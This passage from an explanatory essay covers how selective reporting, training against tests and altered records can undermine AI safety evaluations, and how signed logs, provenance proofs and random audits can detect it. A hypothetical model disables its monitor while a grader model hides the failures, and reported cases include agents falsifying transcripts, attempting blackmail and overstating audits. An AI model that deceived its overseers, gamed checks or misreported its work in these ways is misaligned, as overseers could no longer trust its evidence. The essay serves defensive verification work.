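The excess-significance test is easier to adapt. Suppose Tarn 3's developer reports ten evaluations of 50 trials each, all without a failure, while its monitoring of ordinary use shows tampering in 1% of tasks. At that rate, all ten evaluations would be free of failures only about 0.7% of the time, so probably either some results are missing or Tarn 3 behaves differently in tests. The test requires an outside estimate of the failure rate, because a safe model would also produce ten evaluations without a failure.

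A regulator with hundreds of evaluations from many developers could make better use of the other tools. For a single safety case, finding out how the results might have been selected is more productive.

### Publishing the best of several models

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images.

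To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the gap, but a company free to choose would publish the 1,069. If that margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

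They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may be real, since testing several versions can show a company which one is better. A second test of the winner with new votes would remove most of the luck. The paper's simulations are less helpful because it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The researchers want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private variants.

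### Training until the tests pass

A developer can similarly select among versions of its own model. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported testing many snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. A critic of the card objected that a developer who keeps adjusting the training until a snapshot passes is bound to release a model that passes. In that case, p and q in the earlier notation are both 1, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. The model may be safe, it may have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests, or it may be recognizing the tests.

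The card doesn't quite fit this description. For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic did generally repeat every evaluation on every snapshot, but it gave decision-makers all the scores that any snapshot had achieved, which is selection in the cautious direction. The card also reports many bad results, which a company that waited for every test to pass would not have had to report. In one scenario, the final Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. The released model also largely kept a tendency to continue escape attempts that seemed to be under way, because Anthropic addressed this problem late in training.

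But some tests clearly did guide the training. Early versions of Opus 4 readily planned terrorist attacks when a prompt told them to, and Anthropic considered this largely fixed after several rounds of changes. Anthropic staff who worked on the assessment told the critic that they had kept varying their tests instead of repeating a fixed set. One accepted that varying the tests doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can also train until its testers' best methods find nothing. Another said they hadn't reserved any tests solely for the end, though they had relied more on tests that hadn't influenced the training. They also stressed that the assessment wasn't meant to be a safety case.

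Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety the more the developer trained against that test. A safety case should report how many snapshots of the model the developer tested and what it changed after each failure. It should also include results from some tests that nobody ran until training was over. If the model fails one of those tests and the developer trains it again, the developer needs a new test.

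### Agents that choose their own analysis

An AI agent can try many analyses at almost no cost. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents analyse whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one of them, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The agents all used the same data, but those with a pro-immigration persona tended to report positive effects and those with an anti-immigration persona negative ones. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40 reports, most human reviewers also found no major error in 31. A reviewer who sees only the final report has little to object to if each analysis is defensible.

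Newer models seem to resist personas. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reproduced the persona effect with Sonnet 4.6, but it vanished with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Newer agents did select heavily among analyses when the researchers asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" about an imaginary job programme that had no effect. They should have found a significant effect about 5% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on new data without any effects, only about 5% of the results were significant, which shows that the analyses were sound and that nearly all the false findings came from the way Luna chose among them.

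A safety team might ask an agent to confirm that a model meets the threshold for release. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated data about hospital mergers and varied the hints about which answer would be welcome. The models that were most accurate without hints were often the most easily swayed by them.

Agents can also change the standard for success without changing the estimates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told agents to pick the defensible analysis that best matched the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1, one of the two kinds of agent was willing to call the hypothesis supported if either of two measures was significant. Even without such an instruction, agents can choose among many analyses. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150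 Claude Code agents the same financial data and questions, and the agents differed substantially in which measures they used.

### What logs and replays reveal

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* traced the selection of results in two automated research systems to a design fault. The component that chose which experiment to pursue or report could see the scores on the final test. The researchers gave it five experiments, then reversed the final scores so that the experiment with the worst results during development had the best final score. The AI Scientist v2, one of the two systems, never chose that experiment before the reversal but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards.

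An AI auditor that read only the papers caught 32% of the projects with this kind of selection and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. When it could also read the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. The likelihood ratio of a clean audit therefore rose from about 1.1, which made it nearly worthless as evidence, to 2.2. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The researchers planted some of the other kinds of fault in the study by hand, which may have made those easier to find.

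Logs can help find omitted results only if they include the discarded runs. Even people searching in good faith can miss a batch, as Anthropic did in July, and proving cryptographically that a log is complete is a separate problem.

Gunsilius and colleagues detect selection without relying on the agent's log. Their method uses the fact that a developer can reset an agent and run it again, which nobody can do with a human analyst. After an agent has chosen its analysis, they run that analysis on random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples by whether the result looks at least as strong as the original or weaker, then give the subsamples to fresh copies of the agent. If the copies choose the same analysis more often on the subsamples where its result looks strong, the agent is selecting on results.

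They tried this on an analysis of the immigration data by GPT-6-Luna, which had reported a p-value of 0.0123. Fresh copies chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 subsamples where it looked strong (15.8%) and 32 of 500 where it looked weak (6.4%). The corrected p-value uses both rates:

0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030

The finding survived, but with weaker support. Luna had written in its log that trying other outcomes was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". A reviewer who accepted that explanation would have missed the selection.

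In the job-programme simulations, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. Each analysis needed 640 more runs of the agent with the same model and settings. The correction also relies on the agent accurately reporting which analysis it ran, so it suits careless or eager agents better than deceptive ones. When the programme had a modest real effect on employment, the corrected test missed it more often than a test that the researchers had chosen in advance, detecting an effect 49.5% of the time compared with 78.8%.

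### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date, before anyone sees the results. For a safety evaluation, the plan should name the model version, tasks, grader and number of runs, and state when the developer may exclude a run and what result counts as a pass. Tarn 3's developer had fixed the number of runs and the 1% limit but had no rule for exclusions, so the agent could drop 7 failures.

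Medicine has some evidence that registration changes what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American trials on heart disease from before and after 2000, when registration began. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other things also changed over those decades, including the quality of the standard care that new treatments had to beat.

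In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, which removes most of the reason to hide a disappointing one. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate doubtful findings, which would lower their success rate anyway. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists' first hypotheses are right 96% of the time. For a safety case, a reviewer could similarly approve the evaluation plan and the developer could commit to publishing the outcome.

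Declaring the number of runs in advance lets reviewers check whether any were left out. If the plan specified 1,000 runs and the report covers 980, someone has to explain the other 20. But the agent could still secretly run the whole test several times and submit the best set of 1,000. The count of launched runs, including crashed and repeated ones, should therefore come from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the records of the company that rents out the computers.

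An outside reviewer can make some of the remaining choices. Many evaluations use a random seed, a number that determines which tasks a program draws or how it varies them. An agent that can try 20 seeds can keep the one with the most favorable result. If the reviewer chooses the seed after the developer has frozen the model, the code and the grader, the agent can't select it this way. The reviewer could also choose the tasks, if the pool is large enough and no model has trained on it. A developer can get a similar benefit by freezing a test while only Tarn 2 exists and later running it once on Tarn 3, since nobody could have adjusted the test to suit the new model.

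An agent could preregister fifty slightly different plans and cite only the one that worked, so reviewers need to see all of the developer's registered plans. Published plans may also end up in training data, and the next model could then learn what the tests look like. A developer can avoid that by giving the plan to a reviewer in confidence.

### Testing that nobody can plan

Much safety testing can't follow a plan, because the testers don't yet know what they are looking for. If the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had settled on a plan during their first visit, it would probably have left out the search that revealed the falsified transcripts. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, also have to change their approach whenever the model does something unexpected.

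Testers need room to explore, which is a good reason not to register every test, but this applies much more to finding failures than to ruling them out. If a tester discovers after 300 attempts that Tarn 3 will disable its monitor, the discovery is real, and the number of attempts matters only for estimating how often this happens. The value of a clean result, however, depends on how many other tests the developer ran and what it did with them. A developer can therefore explore freely, then write a plan for testing the claims that its safety case relies on and carry it out on new runs.

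Exploration that finds nothing is still some evidence if the report describes how much was done. Anthropic's Opus 4 system card did this roughly, citing several evaluation designs, dozens of task variants and dozens of hours of human review to support the conclusion that the model wasn't making subtle attempts at self-preservation. Exact counts would be better, as would a list of the ideas the testers had no time to try.

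## Records that show where evidence came from

A count of launched runs is only useful if nobody can secretly change it, or the transcripts behind it, after the results come in. A developer can use long-established software engineering tools to show that a transcript has not changed since the day of the test. Newer methods can also show which model produced the transcript.

### Hashes and signatures

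A cryptographic hash is a number of fixed length calculated from the whole contents of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number. Its hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who hashes the same file with the same function gets the same number, but nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a given hash, and guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A reviewer who has the hash of the original transcript can therefore tell if even one character has changed, though not which one.

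A hash reveals almost nothing about a long file, so a developer can publish the hashes of confidential transcripts. Short records are riskier. If a file contains only "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches. The usual remedy is to add a random number to each record before hashing it and keep that number secret until a reviewer needs it.

A digital signature adds information about who made the record. The signer has two linked keys, a private one for signing and a public one that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this record, but not that the signer was honest. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for checking replies from commercial AI models, Song (2026) objects to signed receipts because they come from the party under suspicion. An agent that obtains the private key can also sign forgeries.

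Each new log entry can include the hash of the one before, which protects the order of the log. If someone alters entry 400, it no longer matches the hash in entry 401, and repairing entry 401 breaks the match with entry 402. A forger with the key could still rebuild the whole chain in seconds, or cut off the last 50 entries and leave a shorter, valid chain. The chain therefore offers much better protection if someone outside holds a copy of the latest hash.

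### One hash for a million transcripts

A Merkle tree lets a developer publish one hash for a million transcripts instead of a million hashes. With eight transcripts, for example, the developer hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this gives two hashes, then one, called the root. Changing any transcript changes every hash above it, including the root.

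Suppose a reviewer has the root and wants to check transcript 3. The developer sends the transcript and three hashes: the hash for transcript 4, the combined hash for transcripts 1 and 2, and the combined hash for transcripts 5 to 8. The reviewer hashes transcript 3, joins the result to the hash for transcript 4 and hashes the pair, then repeats this step with each of the other two hashes in turn. If the final result equals the root, transcript 3 belonged to the published set. The reviewer doesn't have to see the other seven transcripts.

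Each doubling of the set adds one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for about a million transcripts (2^20 = 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. For the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search for break-ins, 29 would be enough. With a simple chain, a reviewer might have to work through hundreds of thousands of entries to connect one transcript to the published hash.

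The root protects the transcripts only after the developer has given it to someone else. Suppose Tarn 3's runs finish on Monday, the developer sends the root to a reviewer that evening, and Tarn 2 starts grading on Tuesday. If Tarn 2 then deletes the lines in which Tarn 3 disables the monitor, it can't find any set of hashes that connects the edited transcript to the root. But if it had made the same edit on Monday afternoon, the root would match the edited transcript.

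A developer could also run the whole test several times, send out a root for each set of runs, and cite only the best set. Reviewers therefore need to see every root, preferably in one public log. The root also doesn't show that the runs were done on Monday rather than earlier. To show that, the runs need to include something nobody knew before then, such as a random seed the reviewer chose that morning.

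### Recording a run so that nobody can rewrite it

Suppose Tarn 3's developer repeats the hypothetical evaluation with better records. Before each run, a launch service assigns the next number and logs it. If run 612 crashes, an agent can't delete its entry without leaving a gap between 611 and 613. The log would contain 1,025 entries, including the 25 crashed runs, and whoever writes the report would have to explain why it covers fewer.

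A recorder on a separate machine copies every message between Tarn 3 and its tools, so Tarn 3 shouldn't be able to reach the recorder even if it takes over the computer it is working on. A similar separation protected OpenAI's stored transcripts in the Hugging Face incident.

The recorder signs each entry within seconds, because anyone with access could change an unsigned entry without leaving a trace. The private key stays in a hardware module that signs whatever the recorder sends but doesn't release the key. The entries then go into append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Staff who find a mistake add a correction and leave the original in place, as regulations already require of laboratories that test medicines.

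Running the tests, grading them and recording the results need separate credentials. The agent that runs the tests can request a run number but can't write to the log, and the grader can read the transcripts but not edit them. Neither can use the signing key. This separation is hard to maintain because somebody has to fix the recorder when it breaks, and at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 did a lot of that kind of repair work on evaluation infrastructure.

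The programs therefore need a signed history too, covering the task files, the recorder, the scaffold, the grader's instructions and model version, and the script that excludes runs. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, links each version to the previous one by its hash. The developer can sign each change and store, with every grade, the hash of the grader that produced it. A reviewer could then see, for example, that someone changed the exclusion rule two hours after the grades came in.

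Numbering covers only the runs that go through the launch service. If an agent can reach Tarn 3 another way, it can try out versions of the test without leaving a record until it finds one that Tarn 3 passes. The developer can make this harder by sending all use of the model through one gateway that logs every request, then comparing the log with the computing bill.

A complete numbered log is also useful when nobody is cheating. With one, Anthropic would probably have noticed immediately that its July search for break-ins had missed a set of transcripts.

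### Standards from software supply chains

None of these parts is new. Software companies need to know that the program they ship comes from the code their engineers reviewed. In 2020, attackers changed SolarWinds' network software while the company was compiling it, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered version. Reviewing the company's stored source code would not have revealed the change. A set of transcripts could similarly be changed between the test and the report.

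in-toto, a framework that began at New York University, covers the whole path. The owner of a project signs a plan that lists each step and who may carry it out. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement with the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. A program then checks that the right party signed each statement and that every step started from the files the previous one produced. For Tarn 3, the steps would be designing the tasks, running them, grading, analysing and writing up. If someone edited the transcripts after the runs and before the grading, the hashes from those two steps would disagree.

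SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) ranks how far a reader can trust such statements. Its first level for building software requires only that a statement exist. The second requires a hosted service to produce and sign the statement. The third also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps. A safety case would need something like the third level, because an agent that runs an evaluation works inside one of those steps.

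A transparency log is a public, append-only Merkle tree. The best-known ones record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. As the log grows, its operator can prove with a few hashes that the new tree contains all of the old one, so the operator can't quietly drop an entry. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so outsiders compare the root hashes they have received. Someone also has to read the log. A bank can report a certificate for its own website that it never requested, but a suspicious entry in a log of AI evaluations might go unnoticed for years if no one has a reason to look.

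### Traces in a spreadsheet

Most researchers never planned to prove where their data came from, so investigators have to use whatever traces the researchers' software left behind. In June 2023, Data Colada published "Clusterfake", a post about another experiment in the paper that contained the suspicious car mileage data. The experiment tested whether people report their earnings more honestly if they sign at the top of the form instead of the bottom. Someone had sorted the spreadsheet by group and then by participant number, but a few rows were out of place.

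An Excel workbook is a bundle of smaller files, and one of them, calcChain.xml, lists the cells that contain formulas. Excel uses the list to track the order in which to calculate them, according to Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata*. Office Watch's *How Excel's hidden CalcChain can catch data cheats* explains that the file can also show that someone has moved a cell, even if change tracking was off. In an example from tidychain, a software package for examining these files, someone enters formulas in rows 1, 2 and 3 and then moves row 3 to the top. The file still lists the formulas in the order the person created them.

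Data Colada used the file to argue that some of the misplaced rows had been moved from one group to another. Those rows also supported the paper's hypothesis unusually strongly. Excel can rearrange the list when one formula depends on another, so the tidychain guide overstates when it says that the order of creation never changes. The file is better evidence when it agrees with a separate sign of tampering, as it did here with the participant numbers.

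A Harvard professor who co-wrote the paper denied falsifying data. In August 2023 she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million. She suggested that research assistants had made honest mistakes or that someone had tampered with her files, but Harvard's investigators accepted neither explanation. A judge dismissed her defamation claims in 2024, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

The spreadsheet could not have shown who was responsible, because the file records the order of formulas but not who moved them. A signed history would at least have identified the account that made each change. The method also works only against people who don't know about it. Anyone who has read the post can remove the old list by copying the values into a new workbook, and a language model was probably trained on the post.

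### Proving which model took the test

A signed transcript doesn't show which model wrote it, so Tarn 2 could still pass off a safer model's results as Tarn 3's. The same doubt arises after release. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, an auditor would like to know whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version that their results no longer apply to.

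A hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would identify the model. But developers keep weights secret, so an outsider can't calculate the hash or tell whether the tested model matches the hash the developer supplied.

One answer is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves for safety tests. The developer encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send them to the enclave, so neither has to show the other its secrets. The enclave runs the test, issues an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and publishes the attestation in a transparency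 log. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can check that its hash matches the one in the attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model that they compressed to fit in Amazon's enclaves. Those enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the uncompressed model on a GPU produced 202 a second at $0.12. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. They think a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves would probably cost only about five times as much as ordinary use.

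The design has other weaknesses that faster chips won't fix. It allows a developer to test a compressed model and release the full one, with an attestation that the first came from the second. In the experiment, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the full one 58.9%, so a reader couldn't assume that the two would behave alike on a safety test. The enclave also releases only a single overall result, so there are no transcripts to reread. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, although researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Repeating the test on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to pass off, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights.

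A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a manufacturer. It lets a developer prove the result of a calculation to others without revealing secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer publishes the model's answers, the hash of its weights, and a proof that a model with that hash gave those answers. A developer that had made up the answers could not produce the proof.

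Proving was slow, so South and colleagues suggested that a developer "predict, then prove". The developer would give each answer immediately and supply the proof later, or only if someone challenged the answer. They demonstrated the method on models ranging from handwritten-digit recognizers to nanoGPT, a language model too small to need a safety case. They also noted that a proof about test scores shows only that a model with those scores exists. The developer needs further proofs to show that its customers are using that model.

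### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that works on a large model. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. With FlashProve, the developer publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights, much as a hash would, and then attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it.

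Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports how much time and storage FlashProve needs. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, and it then covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100, a high-end GPU, could prove about 110 tokens a second, and proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB, and a computer without a GPU could check it in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, more than 5,000 times as long as FlashProve, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

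That is a lot of computation for everyday use, but perhaps not for a safety evaluation. If Tarn 3's 1,000 runs averaged 50,000 tokens each, one H100 could prove them all in a little over five days. The length of the runs would be a bigger obstacle. FlashProve works on stretches of up to 1,024 tokens, and many transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were millions of tokens long.

FlashProve also checks less of each reply than people might expect. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and lists how FlashProve differs from it. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model considers most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check how the model chose at random among the likely tokens, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as complete. Accepting shortened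 replies is a problem for safety evaluations because a transcript can end just before the misconduct, as five of Tarn 3's did.

The proof also applies to a modified version of the model that a company would normally run. Language models usually calculate with rounded decimals, and the results differ slightly from one machine to another, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Solberg reports that the whole-number version's top-ranked token differs from the usual model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. One different token early in a long run can lead an agent to take entirely different actions. A developer would therefore need to release the whole-number version or show separately that the two behave alike.

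Sable has the same problem to a greater degree, since its version of a 32-billion-parameter model gives a different output from the original at 13.7% of positions. But it proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping point, and it handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number version. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

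Song avoids the stand-in by recording the actual calculations and proving a random sample of them. The full proofs so far cover much smaller models. More importantly, the default settings would let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. A customer checking only whether a company has swapped in a cheaper model may accept this, but someone could hide tampering by changing a few dozen tokens. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work and might still miss such a small change. Song also does not check whether results from outside tools are true, and these results can make up much of an agent's transcript.

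Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. If Anthropic used FlashProve in a safety case for a Claude model, one Claude model would have helped build the tool that supports the evidence about another. The Lean proofs greatly reduce this influence, because a person can concentrate on what the theorems state while a computer checks the proofs. But somebody still has to read those statements, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree.

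Nobody has formally checked the program that generates the proofs. That matters less to a reviewer, because a sound checking program will reject a false proof however it was produced, but a bug in the generating program could still leak the developer's weights. Anthropic describes the whole project as "intermediate progress".

### Unchanged records that are false or incomplete

Provenance can show that a record is unchanged since capture, but not that it was true at capture, that it was complete, or that someone chose it fairly. In the invented evaluation, Tarn 3 tampered with its monitor in 31 runs, and Tarn 2 reported 4 of them. The improved records would reveal just over half of the 27 that Tarn 2 didn't report.

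| What happened to the failed run | Runs | Would the improved records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The run crashed, and the agent kept only a repeat | 8 | Yes, because its number is missing from the results |
| The agent dropped the run from the analysis | 7 | Yes, because the log contains the run and its grade |
| The transcript ended before the tampering | 5 | No, because the recorder signed the shortened version |
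| The grader accepted Tarn 3's excuse | 7 | No, because the grade is genuine |

A reviewer who followed up the first two kinds would count 19 failures in 1,025 runs, or 1.9%. That is below the true rate of 3.0% but well over the developer's limit of 1%, so the records would have changed the decision. The 200 runs of tasks that Tarn 3 couldn't fail would also have flawless records.

Signatures would have helped even less against the falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts, because those entries were already false when they were recorded. The agents may have faked entries as they went along partly because they couldn't access the stored transcripts. If so, keeping the records separate had already prevented them from altering those transcripts.

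The benefit therefore depends on how a model would cheat. In the earlier calculation, an unsafe model had a 10% chance of compromising the evidence, and three passes from one source had a likelihood ratio of 8.6. If half of that 10% came from edits to stored records, and the developer made such edits impossible, the ratio would rise to about 17. If nearly all of the 10% came from behaving well during tests or misleading the grader, preventing edits would hardly change the ratio.

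Signatures and proofs could also make a false transcript more persuasive. A safety case should therefore treat "nobody has changed this record" and "the recorder captured what happened" as separate claims, each with its own evidence. To support the second, the developer could have people carry out a known series of actions in the test environment and compare those actions with the transcript. Trials as long as Tarn 3's longest runs would have exposed the recorder's fixed cutoff before the evaluation began.

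## Re-examining samples of the evidence

A signed transcript can still contain a false entry or a lenient grade, so someone also has to examine the evidence itself. A reviewer can read transcripts, have a different model regrade them, or rerun some of the tests. Nobody can do this for every record, so it matters how many records the reviewer examines and who picks them.

### How many transcripts to read

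Suppose someone has altered a share *r* of the records, and a reader who opens an altered record recognises the alteration with probability *s*. A record picked at random then exposes an alteration with probability *rs*. The chance that *n* random records all fail to expose one is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *rs*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are altered and the reader recognises every alteration, reading 299 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in 7% of transcripts. At that rate, the reader needs 42 records for the same chance, or 85 if they recognise only half of the alterations. The number needed is about 3 divided by *rs*, the share of records altered times the share of alterations the reader recognises.

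| Share of records altered | Reader recognises all | Reader recognises half | Reader recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 85 | 427 |
| 2.6% | 114 | 229 | 1,151 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The 2.6% row represents the earlier forger, who altered only 26 runs in 1,000. Tests of distribution would have little to detect, but reading 114 random transcripts would probably expose the forgery if the reader could recognise the changes. A reader who has only the doctored file can recognise a change only if something in the file looks wrong, so *s* may be low.

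Reading more records can't make up for an *s* of zero. The Hugging Face investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts on their first visit. If those were a random sample, the chance that they included a falsified one was 52% to 89%. On the second visit, the investigators searched every transcript they had, but this didn't help because they searched for a different kind of deception.

The same is true of the invented evaluation. A person who read the transcripts would probably recognise the seven runs in which Tarn 2 accepted a poor excuse. Reading about 350 randomly chosen transcripts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of these runs. That is somewhat fewer than the formula suggests, because the sample would be a third of the whole set. But five transcripts end before the tampering, so reading them would not reveal it.

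### Who picks the sample

The formula assumes that every record is equally likely to be picked. If an agent alters 70 of 1,000 transcripts and also chooses the 42 that a person reads, it can leave out all 70, reducing the chance of discovery from 95% to zero. An honest agent can also bias the sample by choosing transcripts that are short, clear or interesting.

In the Hugging Face investigation, Sol's agents chose most of the snippets that people read, so those spot checks were unlikely to reveal anything the agents had left out. Tracing 100 messages to their source was a better check because the investigators picked the messages at random.

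In a safer procedure, the developer first fixes the full list of records, for example by publishing its root hash. The reviewer then chooses a random seed, and a short program uses it to select which runs to read. The reviewer should get the raw files straight from storage, because an agent that prepares or summarises them could change what the reviewer sees. The agent also shouldn't learn in advance which runs the reviewer will read.

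Reviewers can find faults more efficiently by selecting some runs deliberately than by reading only at random. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from AISI and METR, recommends also looking at runs that nearly hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and tasks with different results on different attempts. A sample chosen this way will contain a higher proportion of faults than the whole archive, so the reviewer must weight the results before estimating how common a fault is.

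Suppose an AI grader flags 40 of 10,000 transcripts. People read all 40 and a random 300 of the other 9,960, so each of the 300 stands for about 33 transcripts. If they find one case that the grader missed, the best estimate is that it missed about 33 in total, nearly as many as it flagged.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used this kind of weighting to check three AI judges. For each judge, a person examined four runs it had flagged, three it had passed and three borderline ones. Two of the judges agreed with the person on every run the person could decide. This agreement is encouraging, but three passed runs per judge is a very small sample. If half of a judge's passes were wrong, three chosen at random would still all be correct 12.5% of the time.

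### Cases with known answers

A reviewer can measure *s* directly by planting cases with known answers. For example, someone copies 20 real transcripts, deletes the lines in which the model misbehaves or adds false tool outputs, and mixes the altered copies in with the other transcripts. An analyst who finds all 20 probably recognises at least 86% of alterations of that kind. If 59 are planted and the analyst finds them all, the rate is probably at least 95%. If the analyst finds only 10 of 20 planted cases and also reports four real ones, there are probably about eight real ones.

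Re-examining samples works for checking AI analysts as well as people. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 did a security audit of 100 files in which the researchers had planted four defects. It opened 41 files, found none of the defects, and overstated what it had checked. The researchers picked this run as a clear illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. But someone with only the agent's report would not have known how much it had missed.

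*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a simpler known answer to test whether AI monitors use their evidence at all. The researchers added an invented word, "zorblax", to the evidence and to one of several possible accounts of a conversation, then asked the monitor to pick the matching account. A monitor that read transcripts scored 0.99 out of 1. The test can identify useless monitors, but a monitor that passes might still misunderstand what it reads.

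Past incidents make good test cases because they actually happened. Anthropic's wider search found all four known break-ins again, but its new monitor of written reasoning missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has published the transcript of that break-in, so other developers can test their own graders on it, at least until models have trained on it.

Planted cases measure only how well an analyst finds the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. They should therefore range from obvious forgeries to subtle ones, and if Tarn 2 is the analyst, it shouldn't write them. A model that could tell planted cases from real ones could report every planted case and none of the real ones. Dubois and colleagues add that a developer should revalidate its grader whenever it changes the underlying model, because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

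### How far AI graders agree with people

An AI grader can agree very closely with a human about behaviour that is fairly easy to recognise, such as refusals. In a worked example from Dubois and colleagues' guide, an AI grader sorted 400 transcripts by whether and how the model had refused its task, and matched one researcher's labels 99.0% of the time. For more subjective questions, the guide recommends several human raters who haven't seen the AI's answers.

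Judging the quality of evidence is harder. *Hearsay* (2026) asked AI examiners what share of the evidence in agents' records rested on something other than the agents' own words. All of them overestimated the share, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's statements about a simulation had a similar weakness.

People disagree with one another too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers and agreed on 66.5% of them. On the pairs where the researchers agreed, a panel of older open models matched their verdict only 57.1% of the time. Always choosing the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%.

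### Graders that prefer their own work

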